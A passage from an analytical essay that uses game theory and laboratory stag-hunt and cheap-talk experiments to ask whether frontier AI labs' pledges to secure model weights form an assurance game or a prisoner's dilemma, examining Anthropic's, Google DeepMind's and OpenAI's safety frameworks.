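The threshold formula explains much of this difference. A student choosing between 7 and 1 should pick 7 if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will. That requires 50% trust in a single partner, but about 95% trust in each of fifteen others. Six labs are closer in number to the pair than to the large group, but they still need far more trust in one another than two labs would.

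Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also removed the cost of picking high numbers for a few rounds. Nearly everyone then picked 7, but the groups soon fell back to 1 when the cost returned. Several rounds of successful cooperation had not made the students trust one another once cooperation was expensive. Similarly, labs that have all adopted cheap protections may be no more ready to rely on one another for expensive ones.

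*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), by Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck, examined the size of the payoffs. Each group of eight people played one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds, with changing partners. In the table, "stag" is the choice that pays only if the partner makes it too.

| Stakes | Both choose stag | Stag alone | Hare alone | Both choose hare |
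|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Medium | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Small | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

In all three games, hare is risk-dominant, and a player should choose stag only if at least 80% sure that the partner will too. The games differ in how much a player loses by choosing wrongly. If the partner chooses hare, a player who chooses stag loses 40 in the first game but only 12 in the last. When the stakes were larger, players responded more strongly to the payoffs, and their groups were more likely to end up all choosing hare.

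Doubling every payoff in the labs' assurance game would also leave the threshold at 60% but double the loss from a mistake. So the growing importance of AI doesn't by itself make the labs more likely to cooperate, and it may lead them to skimp on security sooner if they start out distrustful. It makes cooperation more likely only if it raises the value of mutual security faster than the value of a head start.

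The students' results are not a reliable forecast for AI companies. The students could not talk and played for about a dollar a round, whereas labs can negotiate, publish evidence and hire one another's former staff. On the other hand, students in the large groups always learned exactly what the lowest choice had been, while no lab knows exactly how weak its least secure rival is.

### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

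Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains something close to an assurance game. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, though it also narrowed the range of insiders it had to guard against. GovAI explains that the original policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic says these promises applied whatever other developers did.

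In Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic began separating what it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not arisen yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

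The two lists are similar for less dangerous models and differ more for more dangerous ones. For a model that helps people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, the industry-wide recommendation includes precautions against opportunistic theft, and Anthropic expects to meet it continuously. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, the recommendation is security roughly at SL4, while Anthropic promises protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For a model that automates AI research, the recommendation is again roughly SL4, while Anthropic plans to fund "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. A lab with the payoffs in the previous section would draw up similar lists, because it would pay for inexpensive security on its own but for expensive security only if other labs did the same.

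The recommended security level also depends on who takes part. Anthropic would base it on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide regime, and developers inside the regime would not have to guard their weights against one another. Each new participant could make security cheaper for the rest, which in the model lowers how sure each lab must be of the others.

Appendix A of the policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. It concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research. The appendix was still in force in version 3.4, which Anthropic listed as current on a page it updated on 2 December 2026.

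| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
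| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise for when it is ahead fits either reading. If no rival has a comparable model, thieves cannot steal one elsewhere, so the leader gets the shared gain s by securing its own model. It also has little to fear from falling behind. In the assurance case, security would then be worth 2 + 5 − 4 = 3 to a lab acting alone. A lab that would exploit a careful rival could make the same promise, since no rival is close enough to exploit.

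The promise to match competitors if they are all careful fits the assurance game, because it is a promise to prefer R to T. It requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so one careless company releases everyone else, as in the six-lab case. The appendix leaves out perhaps the most likely situation, a close race in which most competitors are careful and one is not. In that situation, Anthropic promises only to try to copy any good safeguard that it can practically adopt.

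Since version 3.1, Anthropic has said explicitly that it might also pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up.

### Google's and OpenAI's clauses

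Google DeepMind described its problem in similar terms in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025. It called the safety of advanced AI a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits people everywhere whether or not they help to pay for it, and warned that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The corresponding paragraph of version 3.1, from April 2026, also calls security a "global public good" but omits the warning.

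Google's pledge therefore appears to have become less conditional. The recommended security has also risen a little. For models that help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the earlier version recommended SL2, while the current one recommends "Security Level 2+", which may add dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Both versions recommend SL4 on the condition that the whole field adopts it.

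Other changes go the opposite way. Under version 2.0, Google might lower its recommendations for a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In version 3.1, the comparison is with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied", since extra protection then brings little benefit. A rival's poor security can now justify a lower recommendation, whether or not the rival's model has done any harm. Google can also go ahead with a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of comparable models.

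OpenAI's clause more openly allows for lowering safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

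The trigger for this clause is a release, which everyone can see. This works well for safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests, because outsiders can test a released model for them. It works less well for preventing theft, because a rival can neglect the security of its weights without releasing anything. OpenAI may also drop the clause. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, a considerable expense when rivals might not match it.

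### Matching can lower standards

All three companies would say that their clauses help keep standards up, or at least limit the damage when a rival lowers its own. Whether the clauses do this depends on their wording. Suppose five labs protect comparable models at SL3 and a sixth at SL2, which is too weak for the risk.

Under Google's clause, each of the five labs could defend a drop to SL2 as adequate because it would match the sixth lab's security, and the clause would not oblige the sixth to improve. Under OpenAI's clause, a lab could also lower its security, but only to a level above SL2. Under Anthropic's appendix, the sixth lab's carelessness would cancel the commitment to match the careful labs, and each lab would do whatever it had already planned.

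The downward adjustments are defensible, since a lab's extra protection does little for the public while thieves can steal an equally good model elsewhere. But this reasoning depends on the rival's behaviour being fixed. If each lab points to the weakest comparable model and lowers its own security, the labs end up at the equilibrium where everyone skimps. Students in Van Huyck's large groups reached the corresponding low-effort outcome in ten rounds.

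Anthropic allows itself a version of the same argument, but with conditions. It can justify going ahead with a risky model partly on the ground that other companies' models already impose much of the risk. It must then publish a report that compares it with its competitors and describes what it has done to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use but do not stop Anthropic from using it.

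### Evidence that may never arrive

Matching upwards has a different weakness, which is that it may never start. In the worked case a lab needs to be only 60% sure of its rivals, but "strong evidence" suggests a much higher threshold. If it means 95% confidence that all five rivals are careful, a lab must be about 99% sure of each one. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

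Insisting on 95% certainty would make sense for a lab that loses 19 times as much by trusting wrongly as by distrusting wrongly. Some labs may be in that position. But a lab can also demand strong evidence because it would rather not have to act on the promise, and outsiders can't tell which is the case because they can't measure the two losses.

Two labs with identical copies of Appendix A could wait for each other indefinitely. Each promises to match its rival once the rival can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If neither can, neither promise takes effect, even though both labs have kept their word. One lab has to go first, and in the worked case it ends up 3 worse off if its rival does not follow. Anthropic says it intends to invest in demonstrations of safety that others can check, and hopes they will do the same. A later section covers how labs could supply such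 evidence about security without helping thieves.

### The same clause, written for another reason

A lab with prisoner's dilemma payoffs could copy any of these clauses. It can promise to match its rivals when it has strong evidence, because it decides what counts as strong. Until then, it can skimp on security without breaking the promise. When evidence arrives, it can ask for more. The promise hardly constrains such a lab, and making it sounds better than admitting a decision to spend less.

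Critics of the companies suspect something of this kind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the change from the previous policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, saying that its document "isn't much of a commitment". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause about rivals also drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

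Broken promises matter to the assurance reading because a rival that has watched a lab replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one will give less weight to the lab's next promise. Anthropic could reply, with some justification, that a promise to stop alone was never very believable, and that a shorter list of things it will do whatever its rivals do gives them something firmer to rely on. But that list would be more convincing if it included all of the company's goals for improving its security. Those are in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

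Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a more optimistic account of how labs influence one another. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract talented people and sometimes customers, so other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

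This argument is about changing the payoffs, and it can considerably strengthen the case for assurance. Suppose a careful lab wins recruits worth 1 from a careless rival. A lab that keeps the pledge alone then loses 2 instead of 3, and one that skimps alone gets 0 instead of 1. Each lab now needs to be 40% confident that the other will keep the pledge, down from 60%, and keeping becomes the risk-dominant choice. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a recruit can judge a published policy much more easily than how well a company protects its weights. He also grants that the race to the bottom is "very real", and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead, where its example is most powerful.

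Some details of the texts would be odd choices for a lab that only wanted an excuse. Anthropic has promised to publish a report on its risks every three to six months and to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It has also promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard even if other competitors are careless. Google dropped a sentence that would have excused almost any shortfall. These details modestly favour the assurance reading, but they also fit the prisoner's dilemma reading, because reports and procedures cost far less than SL4, and Google's more specific exceptions may serve the same purpose as the sentence it removed.

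The companies' requests to governments and to each other are a further clue. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's leaders want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Amodei wants legislation that includes audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

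In Sen's assurance problem, audits and inside evaluators would be enough. The wish for legal limits suggests that at least some lab leaders do not expect information alone to work. Their doubts may be about other labs, since a lab that would match any careful rival still has good reason to want enforcement if it suspects that another would not.

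## The prisoner's dilemma reading: labs that gain by quietly falling short

On the prisoner's dilemma reading, labs are right to suspect one another. Each would fall short of its security pledge even if it were certain that its rivals were keeping theirs, provided that nobody noticed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the wider AI race in July 2026, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August, rejects it. Whether it fits the security pledges is a separate matter, which turns on four premises:

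1. Security slows a lab down, so c is large.
2. Much of the harm from a theft falls on other people, so s is small.
3. A lead over rivals is valuable, so g is large.
4. Outsiders can't easily see a shortfall, so no penalty reduces T.

In the worked case with g = 5, T is 5 and R is 3, a difference of g + c − a − s = 2. A lab therefore skimps even when it is certain that its rival will keep the pledge.

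In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting a rival gives a lab little more reason to keep the pledge. If a lab thinks its rival will keep the pledge with probability p, its expected payoff from skimping is 3 − p higher than from keeping it, so going from complete distrust to complete trust only reduces the advantage of skimping from 3 to 2. In the assurance game, a lab does better by keeping the pledge if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so.

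### How strong the premises are

The premise about cost is the least controversial. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that careful development takes time and money that a company may never recover through sales or avoided lawsuits. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but the paper argues that regulators, courts and customers prevent a race to the bottom on safety by making these companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

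An AI company cannot lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster larger than that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a catastrophe that would hit every player cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy, so making it worse deters nobody. The harm from theft cancels out in the same way if Lab A expects thieves to get an equally good model from Lab B anyway. But if B is careful, the harm does not cancel out, because A's own carelessness would let the thieves in. A would then skimp on security only if its leaders cared about no more than a modest part of the harm to strangers.

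The value of a lead is the hardest to estimate. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays reports that Anthropic's prospectus lays out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If skipping one security control let OpenAI release a model early enough to add 0.1% to its value, the gain would be $1.4 billion, compared with the $24 million a year that a limit on outgoing data was worth in the earlier example. But nobody has published an estimate of what a few months' lead is worth, and being first is not always best. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can cause premature deployment, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

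### Hidden action

Economists call a choice that others cannot observe a *hidden action*. An insurer can't watch how carefully its customers drive, but it hears about their accidents. Thefts of model weights are hard to detect, because a competent thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place. Even if every theft came to light, a clean record would be only weak evidence that a lab was not skimping on security. Suppose skimping raises the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 10%. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is skimping should lower that estimate only to 48% after a year without a theft.

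A lab that skimps gets the payoff of 5 only while its rival keeps the pledge. A rival that noticed would skimp too, to get 0 rather than −3, and the first lab would then also get 0. So the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma is to skimp without being noticed.

The prisoner's dilemma reading fits security better than it fits most safeguards. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which two AI companies negotiate an informal standard against abuse and each could "quietly loosen" its safeguards. The company that does so wins the risky customers the other turns away. But those customers have to find out that the safeguards are looser, and the competitor can find out the same way. By contrast, a lab that skimps on security gains time and can do so without anyone outside knowing.

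*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how much concealment can matter. In its model, two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to advance while safety research moves at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms can *race* at full speed or *pace* themselves to stay level with safety research.

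Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Two firms that start level with safety can then sustain pacing whenever both do at least as well by pacing as by racing. They are certain to race only if the risk is so low that both prefer racing, which is deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's progress is hidden until it deploys a model. At intermediate levels of risk, if progress stays hidden too long, pacing fails because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and keep it afterwards. Both firms would be better off pacing.

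With numbers close to those in one of their examples, the formula gives a firm's future a value of 0.40, relative to its current rate of profit, if both firms pace. If the firm races, the value is 0.34 when the rival notices at once and races too, and 0.42 when the rival never notices. In this case, secrecy alone is enough to make a firm race when it would otherwise pace. At high levels of risk, however, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives any delay in the rival noticing.

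Their firms hide capabilities rather than poor security, and a capability becomes public when the firm deploys it. Rivals can't tell from a new model whether its developer put off a security upgrade to finish it sooner, so they may never notice the security shortfall.

### A shortfall that leaves every statement true

A lab can gain by falling short of its pledge without abandoning it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting their model weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A hypothetical lab has made this commitment and published four statements about how it meets it.

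| Published statement | What the lab does |
|---|---|
| A dedicated team works on insider threats. | The plan called for twenty people, and the lab has hired eight. |
| Two people approve every request for access to weights. | The second approver accepts each request within seconds, because refusals hold up experiments. |
| Employees with access to weights pass a background check. | The lab checks them once, when it hires them, and does not check contractors. |
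| We are introducing limits on outgoing data. | The lab has put the limits off for six months so that a training run can finish on time. |

All four statements are true. But a bribed contractor could get access in seconds and send the weights out through a connection that the new limits would have restricted, and eight people might well miss it. The lab promised roughly SL3 and may be providing SL2.

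A lab can fall short of its pledge without anyone lying or deciding to break it, because security staff are hard to recruit and training runs overrun. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can fail to cooperate without intending to, and that an unclear agreement gives others no clear violation to respond to. A rival that somehow learned about the twelve vacancies could not tell whether the lab was cheating or struggling to hire.

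Partial shortfalls can also pay when outright violations don't. Suppose that doing half of what the pledge requires brings half the gain of doing nothing. Outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing a lab that does nothing but only a 5% chance of noticing one that does half, and exposure costs a lab 6. With g = 5, the payoffs become:

| The lab's choice | Rival keeps | Rival does half | Rival skimps |
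|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Do half | 3.7 | 0.95 | −1.8 |
| Skimp | 2 | −0.5 | −3 |

Doing half is the best choice whatever the rival does, so both labs do half and get 0.95 each, when they could have had 3. The threat of exposure stops them from ignoring the pledge but doesn't make them keep it, so an outsider who looked only for flagrant violations would find none.

### RAND's model of two countries

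The formal models behind this reading are mostly about AI safety in general rather than theft. They can still be relevant because, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes, incentives in AI safety can have the same structure as those in information security. But each model has to be checked against what is different about theft.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance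 falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by an amount, here called K, that reflects the added risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating is dominant, and the game a prisoner's dilemma, if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than K. Otherwise the countries are in what RAND calls a coordination game, which here has the payoffs of an assurance game. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so that the left-hand side is 16:

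| Cost of catastrophe | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| K = 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 24 | Assurance game |

Even in the assurance game, a country must be 80% sure (16 divided by 20) that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own better choice. The difference between P (the payoff when both accelerate) and S (the payoff when only the rival does) is 16 in both rows. Once a rival accelerates, a country faces the risk of catastrophe whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe no longer affects its choice.

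RAND's assumption that one reckless player creates the whole risk fits theft fairly well, because a thief needs only one badly guarded model. The fixed prize for coming first fits less well, because a lab that wins by neglecting security may have its model stolen. That possibility narrows the gap between A and B and weakens the temptation. RAND's model also assumes that both countries agree on the risks and that governments guide what companies do. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a similar analysis and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

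### How the number of firms matters

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk rises.

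Firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also reduce the risk, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed, but above that number it increases the risk.

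If this applied to the pledges, a new competitor would make every lab slightly more inclined to skimp on security. But the result depends on how the model describes the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes them less reckless. Neither model is a safe basis for predicting how a seventh or eighth leading lab would affect security.

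Pledges can also have more effect in the NBER model than in a strict prisoner's dilemma. If one firm in that model can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals slow down too. A rival's promise changes nothing in the strict version, where each lab has only two choices and does better by skimping whatever the others do. Where labs choose how much to spend, a believable pledge by one could make the others somewhat more careful, even if none of them did everything it had promised. Such a pledge is hard to make believable, because a lab can cut its insider-threat team from twenty people to eight without changing its written policy.

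### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. Their definition of responsible development includes security, meaning the prevention of attacks on AI systems, takeovers and misuse. This definition is closer to the pledges than the RAND and NBER models are, though it is much broader than guarding weights. Four of the factors are payoffs, and the fifth, trust, is the probability p. The table shows what effect each factor would need to have, on its own, to change the case with g = 5.

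| Factor | In the labs' game | Change needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | Higher p | No change is enough | Both still skimp |
| Shared Upside | Higher R | R rises from 3 to above 5 | Assurance game |
| Low Advantage | Lower T | T falls from 5 to below 3 | Assurance game |
| Low Exposure | Higher S | S rises from −3 to above 0 | Chicken |
| Shared Downside | Lower P | P falls from 0 to below −3 | Chicken |

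In an assurance game, all five factors make a lab readier to keep its pledge. In a prisoner's dilemma, only a higher R or a lower T can make a lab want to match a careful rival. Protecting careful labs from losses, or making mutual carelessness more frightening, leads at best to chicken, where one lab still exploits the other. Campaigns that stress how terrible mutual carelessness would be may therefore achieve less than their organisers hope. Askell and colleagues similarly say, in general terms, that whatever solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round.

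### Would a lab really gain?

A defender of the labs might reply that a stolen model hurts its owner most, because a head start won by neglecting security is worth little if thieves copy the model. With g = 5, if the chance of losing the whole head start to thieves were more than 40%, its expected value would fall below 3, and the lab would match a careful rival. The lab would also match a careful rival if *a*, the private gain from security, rose from 2 to more than 4. If the payoffs change this much, the labs are in an assurance game.

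In the $1.4 billion example, even a small drop in the company's value after a theft would reverse the conclusion. The limit on outgoing data cut the yearly chance of theft by eight percentage points. If a theft would reduce a $1.4 trillion company's value by more than 1.25%, the limit is worth more than $1.4 billion a year and the company should not skip it. Nobody knows how investors would react to the theft of a leading model, so the objection can't be dismissed.

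This reading is more convincing for some thefts than for others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make AI companies invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that they neglect catastrophic risks. Their incentives to prevent theft are probably split in a similar way. A criminal who sells a stolen model to competitors hurts the lab that owns it, whereas a spy agency that uses one to design weapons may never take any of the lab's customers. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* that labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than defence projects. Labs have strengthened their security since then, but a company that thinks mainly of its own losses would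 naturally make the comparison he described.

Another objection is that the people who run and staff the labs care about more than winning. Fudenberg and Koh cite a statement on pacing AI development that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to study a kind of worst case. They don't find the assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

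Such concern also changes the payoffs, mainly by raising s. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which care about society's losses would find it easier to sustain pacing. But it may not be enough for most leaders to care, because in Polborn's model the most reckless player alone determines whether a level of danger is an equilibrium. Concern for humanity can also raise g. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes AI companies' leaders as thinking that winning the race "is tantamount to deciding the fate of humanity". A leader who thinks this and distrusts the other labs has a moral reason to want the head start.

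Public appeals for restraint also don't show which game the labs are in. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome rules that bound everyone, but would keep skimping on security until it got them. The appeals are also mostly about the pace of development, and an executive can sincerely want slower development while approving a six-month delay to a security upgrade.

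The remaining objection is that the labs play more than once, which changes the game even if all the payoffs are correct. T is still greater than R in any one round, but a lab that skimps today may lose out tomorrow when its rivals respond. Askell and colleagues observe that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, because the promise of future cooperation makes cooperating now more valuable and the threat of retaliation makes cheating less valuable. They add that very sudden progress in AI would make the game more like a single round. Rivals also have to know about a shortfall before they can retaliate against it.

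## Whether signing a pledge is evidence of keeping it

Before a lab has seen how its rivals behave, their signatures should reassure it only to the extent that labs planning to skimp would refuse to sign. Suppose every lab that means to keep the pledge signs it, and Lab A thinks there is a 50% chance that Lab B means to keep it. If every lab that means to skimp signs too, B's signature leaves A at 50%. If a third of those labs would refuse, the signature raises A's confidence to 60%, which is just enough in the assurance case. With six labs, A must be about 90% sure of each rival, so roughly nine in ten of the labs that mean to skimp would have to refuse.

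### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that such statements can still be useful. Two people who want to eat together, for example, can tell each other where they are going, and neither has a reason to lie.

Farrell and Rabin use two tests for a statement about one's own plans. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests.

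In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the promise "we will meet SL3" gives a lab no reason to keep it and is not evidence that the lab intends to. With g = 5, if the rival believes the promise and keeps its own, the lab gets 5 by skimping and 3 by keeping its pledge. Whatever the lab plans to do, it wants the rival to keep its pledge, because that raises the lab's payoff from 0 to 5 if the lab skimps and from −3 to 3 if it keeps its own. Even a rival that believed the promise would have no reason to respond in kind, since skimping is its best reply to a careful lab.

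### Aumann's argument

In an assurance game the same promise is self-committing, because a lab that has persuaded its rival to keep the pledge gets 3 by keeping its own and 1 by skimping. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that an agreement can have this property and still not be enough to ensure that the players keep it.

A lab that privately intends to skimp, perhaps because it doubts its rival, gets T = 1 if the rival keeps the pledge and P = 0 if the rival skimps, so it signs to encourage the rival to keep the pledge. A lab that intends to keep the pledge signs for the same reason, so the rival learns nothing from the signature. Aumann, quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), concludes that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

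The argument requires T to be greater than P. If it isn't, a lab that intends to skimp gains nothing by misleading its rival, and even a slight dislike of lying would stop it from signing. In the model of the labs, T − P equals g, so a promise is informative only if a lab gains nothing when security slows its rival down. That condition will seldom hold between competitors when security is expensive. It might hold if thieves who found one lab well guarded turned to the other, because a lab that skimped would then be worse off with a careful rival.

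Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but doubted his conclusion, writing that "we suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to get the hunters to hunt the stag together. They compare this case with collusion, where a firm that proposes mutual production cuts gains if its competitor cuts, whether or not the firm intends to cut too. Aumann's argument implies that the proposal should have no effect, yet competition law discourages such conversations, and experiments generally support the law's premise that they can affect behavior.

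In an earlier paper, Farrell suggested that it matters whether someone makes a promise before or after deciding what to do. Someone who has already decided to skimp will say whatever helps, but if the promise comes first, keeping it may become the better choice because the listener now expects it.

### What people do after promising

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested the effect of messages on a stag hunt. The safe choice paid 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing if only one did. According to Charness, no pairs reached the 1,000-point outcome without messages in the last 11 of 22 rounds. The share was 53% when one player could announce a choice beforehand and 90% when both could. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, interprets the messages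 as reassurance, which would explain why pairs did better when both players could send one.

However, a player who chose safely in this game got 800 whatever the partner did, so T equalled P and nobody had a reason to mislead a partner. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared this game with one in which players did have a reason to mislead. In the experiment, 160 people in Manchester played ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In half of the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do. Some sessions used the earlier experiment's payoffs. In the others, a player who chose safely got 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not.

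| | T = P | T > P |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Good outcome with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
| Players who took the risk after announcing that they would | 87% | 45% |

People announced the risky choice about equally often in both games, but in the game with T > P they kept their word less than half the time. Messages also raised the share of mismatched choices in that game from 27% to 47%, so more people took the risk alone and got nothing. The games also differ in how sure a player needs to be of the partner, 80% in one and 87.5% in the other, but this probably does not explain the result, because without messages people played the two games in much the same way.

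Charness tested Aumann's claim and got a much more encouraging result. His 252 participants, most of them students in Barcelona, played ten rounds in changing pairs. In the sessions with messages, one player in each pair sent the other a note about what the sender would do. All three versions of his stag hunt had T above P. In some sessions the sender had to choose before writing the note, and the receiver knew this. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people simply felt bound by what they had written.

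| Game | Good outcome | Senders whose promise to cooperate was true |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | 16% | |
| Stag hunt, promise and then choice | 86% | 94% |
| Stag hunt, choice and then promise | 38% | 57% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise and then choice | 2% | 10% |

Farrell seems to have been right that the order matters. When senders chose their action before sending their message, two of the six groups cooperated almost always and two almost never, and by the most cautious statistical test these sessions did not differ significantly from those without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time but seldom did.

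The disagreement between the Manchester and Barcelona results remains unexplained. Charness repeated the Manchester game that had T above P, using one-way written notes, and 84% of pairs reached the good outcome, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the disagreement. He suggests that people may trust handwriting more than a computer message, or find one promise easier to interpret than two. Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* cites a later stag hunt in which one-way messages produced the good outcome 52% of the time and two-way messages only 34%.

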